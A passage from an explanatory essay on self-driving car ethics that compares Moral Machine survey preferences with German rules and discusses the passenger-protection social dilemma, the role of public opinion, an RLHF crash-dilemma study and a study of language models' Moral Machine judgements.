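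This is a serious limitation because the dilemmas forced people to choose. Participants who thought a car should never consider age could not say so, and had to choose at random or for some other reason. In the example, most participants could hold that view and the result would still look like a public preference for saving the young.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The table compares all nine with the German rules.

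| Factor | Characters or action preferred | German rules |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Human life comes first |
| Number | More over fewer | Not in the act; the commission forbids offsetting victims |
| Age | Young over old | Forbidden |
| Sex | Female over male | Forbidden |
| Fitness | Fit over large | Forbidden |
| Social status | High over low | Forbidden |
| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | People outside must not rank below occupants |
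| Legality | Lawful over unlawful crossing | Not in the dilemma clause |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | Not in the dilemma clause |

A car that followed the survey would therefore break German law on four of the nine factors. Its sensors would also struggle to detect some of these factors. A car can hardly tell a doctor from an unemployed person at a crossing, and if it tried, it would probably rely on clothes or skin colour.

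Preferences also varied between countries, which the researchers sorted into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and several other Asian countries. The preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America. People from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people from more unequal countries treated characters of high and low status more unequally.

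The last result illustrates Wright's objection well. If a carmaker adjusted its software to local opinion, poor pedestrians would get the least protection in the countries where inequality was already greatest. The participants were also volunteers, mostly from Western countries, so a carmaker could not assume that the survey had measured public opinion.

### Other people's cars

People may also want other people's cars to behave differently from their own. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported surveys in which participants generally approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people. In one survey, about three-quarters thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

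This is a social dilemma because each person's sensible choice can leave everybody worse off. Suppose that everyone spends half their travelling time in a car and half on foot. If cars minimise total harm, the yearly risk of death is 2 in a million for passengers and 2 in a million for pedestrians. If cars protect their passengers, it is 1 in a million for passengers and 5 in a million for pedestrians. (These numbers are invented.) Your average risk, in deaths per million, depends on your car and everyone else's:

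| | Others' cars minimise harm | Others' cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises harm | 2 | 3.5 |
| Your car protects passengers | 1.5 | 3 |

A protective car is safer for you whatever other people do. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 3 instead of 2.

A law requiring all cars to minimise harm could solve this, but participants disapproved of such a law and said it would make them less willing to buy a self-driving car. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a law that puts off buyers could cause more deaths than it prevents. The problem is smaller for robotaxis, because the company chooses one setting for its whole fleet and most passengers will never ask what it is.

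It may also be smaller when people think about risk instead of certain death. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl showed a representative sample of people in Germany interactive pictures of ordinary traffic situations and asked how a self-driving car should drive. Participants did not simply choose the manoeuvre that best avoided collisions, and they were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.

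Answers like these are more useful to a planner than answers about trolley cases because they can reveal the weights in a cost function. In the earlier example of a car between a cyclist and a truck, moving towards the truck prevented five cyclist deaths and caused five more passenger deaths over a billion trips. Someone who would move the car gives a cyclist's death at least as much weight as a passenger's. If they would still move it when doing so caused ten more passenger deaths instead of five, they give a cyclist's death at least twice the weight.

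But this works only if participants understand the risks, and nobody can tell a one in 100 million chance of death from a one in 50 million chance by looking at a picture of a road. Participants also risk nothing by being generous in a survey. Buyers might be less willing to give up some of their own safety when choosing a real car, though such a small difference in risk would probably matter less to them than the price.

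### Whether public opinion should count

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who criticised the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, think that regulators should take surveys into account. Their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025) presents the dispute over surveys partly as a conversation between two fictional professors. Principia trusts philosophical and legal argument and thinks surveys trivialise the issues. Skeptico agrees that survey results should not become policy without reflection, but denies that they are worthless. The book's own position, quoted in Hölzer's review, is that regulation should find "sensible ways of accounting for both public morality and traditional moral theory".

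Paulo and Möck, in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, similarly defend a role for empirical research in regulating self-driving cars and reject some criticisms of the Moral Machine. Their position is more modest than the one Wright attacks, because using surveys as evidence doesn't require programming a car to obey the majority.

Surveys of public opinion are also useful in practice, because people will not use cars whose behaviour they find outrageous. Philosophers who ignore public opinion still rely on intuitions, usually their own. Thomson asked colleagues what they thought about the bystander at the switch, and a survey at least puts such questions to more people.

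However, a survey can miss the distinctions that matter most. Kirchmair points out that Foot and Thomson were puzzled that saving five people at the expense of one seems right in some cases and wrong in others. A survey that only asks whether a car should swerve will record a preference for saving more people but not the exceptions.

Paulo and Kirchmair's "Microcar" case is one such exception. The brakes of an empty self-driving car have failed, and it is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a small self-driving car into its path, which would kill the passenger inside. Paulo and Kirchmair think a car may change direction to reduce harm, but nobody may sacrifice the small car's passenger.

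Hölzer objects that no explanation of this difference has convinced many philosophers. He thinks we must either find one that does or abandon the intuition, which in practice would mean no longer redirecting cars. That doesn't follow, because if the two judgements really are inconsistent, we could instead give up the one about the small car and allow both sacrifices. Thomson did later conclude that the bystander may not turn the trolley, but her change of mind doesn't prove that we must stop redirecting cars.

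Hölzer's stronger objection is technical: Paulo and Kirchmair assume cars that can drive anywhere without human help. Real systems have an "operational design domain", the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which they can drive safely, and a car that copes in one domain may not cope in another. The book does make the point that "regulation needs to talk to code", but Hölzer thinks it has too little on how to do this. Like Davnall, he recommends that cars brake by default instead of taking evasive action.

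Surveys seem most useful for questions where the law leaves a range of acceptable answers and expertise doesn't narrow it down, such as how much extra risk passengers should accept to give cyclists more room. Whether to protect women more than men is not such a question, because people who would lose protection have a right to equal treatment whatever the majority prefers. A regulator could therefore decide which factors are forbidden first, then use surveys to help set the weights for the others.

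### Learning from two raters

A developer could also train a model directly on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of behaviours and say which is better. A "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and a second model learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. Chatbot developers commonly use this method. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies it to crash dilemmas.

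Their software would take over from a car's ordinary planner only when braking could not prevent a collision. It would then choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and represented each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians are on each path.

The reward model assumes that a person prefers behaviour *A* to behaviour *B* with probability

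$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where *R* is the reward for each. If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either. If *A*'s reward is higher by 1, they choose *A* about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The total reward weighted this learned reward at 70% and a fixed reward for basic safety at 30%. Mbrice and colleagues compared the model's decisions with the answers that two moral theories were supposed to give. The "utilitarian" answer was the path with the fewest pedestrian casualties, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course.

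The Kantian test showed very little, as they acknowledge, because the correct answer was always to stay on course, so a model could get every answer right while ignoring the scenario. Their optional Kantian reward doesn't match that answer. It subtracts 100 for swerving into somebody but nothing for swerving onto an empty path, so it would allow a harmless swerve that the test counts as wrong.

With human feedback, the model gave the utilitarian answer in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without it, the model's accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the model accurately learned this preference.

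Their own data give several reasons to doubt this. The model did swerve right, but it never swerved left, although left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. People who disliked active intervention would presumably dislike swerving in either direction, so a model that avoids only one direction has probably failed to learn. A model that always swerved left would have scored 50% on the full set.

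Self-sacrifice is also a strange explanation for the wrong answers, because the utilitarian answer counted only pedestrians, so driving the passengers into a wall to save pedestrians would have been correct. The caption of one graph gives another explanation, that the reward model had overfitted to "human preference noise", meaning it had learned accidental features of a small set of judgements.

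The set was very small because the feedback came from only two people, who were recruited from a college population and chosen because they had no training in ethics. Mbrice and colleagues accept that the findings describe only them. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%, so the higher figure must come from a different measurement.

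Human feedback is useful when designers can't write down what they want. If they have already decided to minimise casualties, they can calculate casualties without asking anyone's opinion. When they do need feedback, they have no correct answers to test the model against and must decide whose judgements to trust. The study's two students are clearly too few, and the Moral Machine's results suggest that feedback from two million volunteers might teach a car to discriminate by age and status.

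### Language models and the Moral Machine

Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can answer Moral Machine questions without special training. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models give answers closer to people's. The study covered 75 models and variants, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

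Most of the models judged 10,000 dilemmas described in text. Takemoto calculated the effect of each of the nine factors on a model's choices and compared the results with the human survey. The distance between them is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

where *m*ₖ is the effect of factor *k* on the model's choices and *h*ₖ is its effect on people's. Larger models were closer to people. The distance shrank roughly in proportion to *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>, where *S* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large.

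Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people. Reasoning reduced the fitted distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only about 9% for one with 100 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to show much. Takemoto also relied on estimates of size for models whose developers don't publish it.

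Takemoto describes the result as a scaling law for moral judgement and suggests that larger or reasoning models are more reliable for safety-critical uses. The result doesn't support this, because answering more like the survey's respondents isn't the same as having good judgement. The human answers include preferences for the young, the fit, women and people of high status. A model that treated people equally regardless of these traits, as German law requires, would be further from the survey.

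Suppose the human effects are 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness and 0.1 for sex. (These numbers are invented.) A model that ignores all four, but otherwise matches people exactly, has a distance of

$$\sqrt{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2}\approx0.62$$

Now suppose that the human effect of saving more lives is also 0.5, and that another model matches every human preference except this one. Whether one person dies or five has no effect on its choices, but its distance from human preferences is only 0.5. By Takemoto's measure, it is better aligned with people than the model that obeys the law.

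A better list of preferences would still cover only a small part of driving, because the survey questions, like other trolley cases, supply the facts and start when a collision is already unavoidable. Uber's software in Tempe could have been programmed with the right answer to every dilemma and still hit Herzberg, because it didn't predict that she would cross.

Finally, a model must answer correctly and in time for the car to act. Takemoto gave the reasoning models only half as many dilemmas because they took longer to respond. A planner such as Geisslinger's has to choose a new trajectory every tenth of a second.
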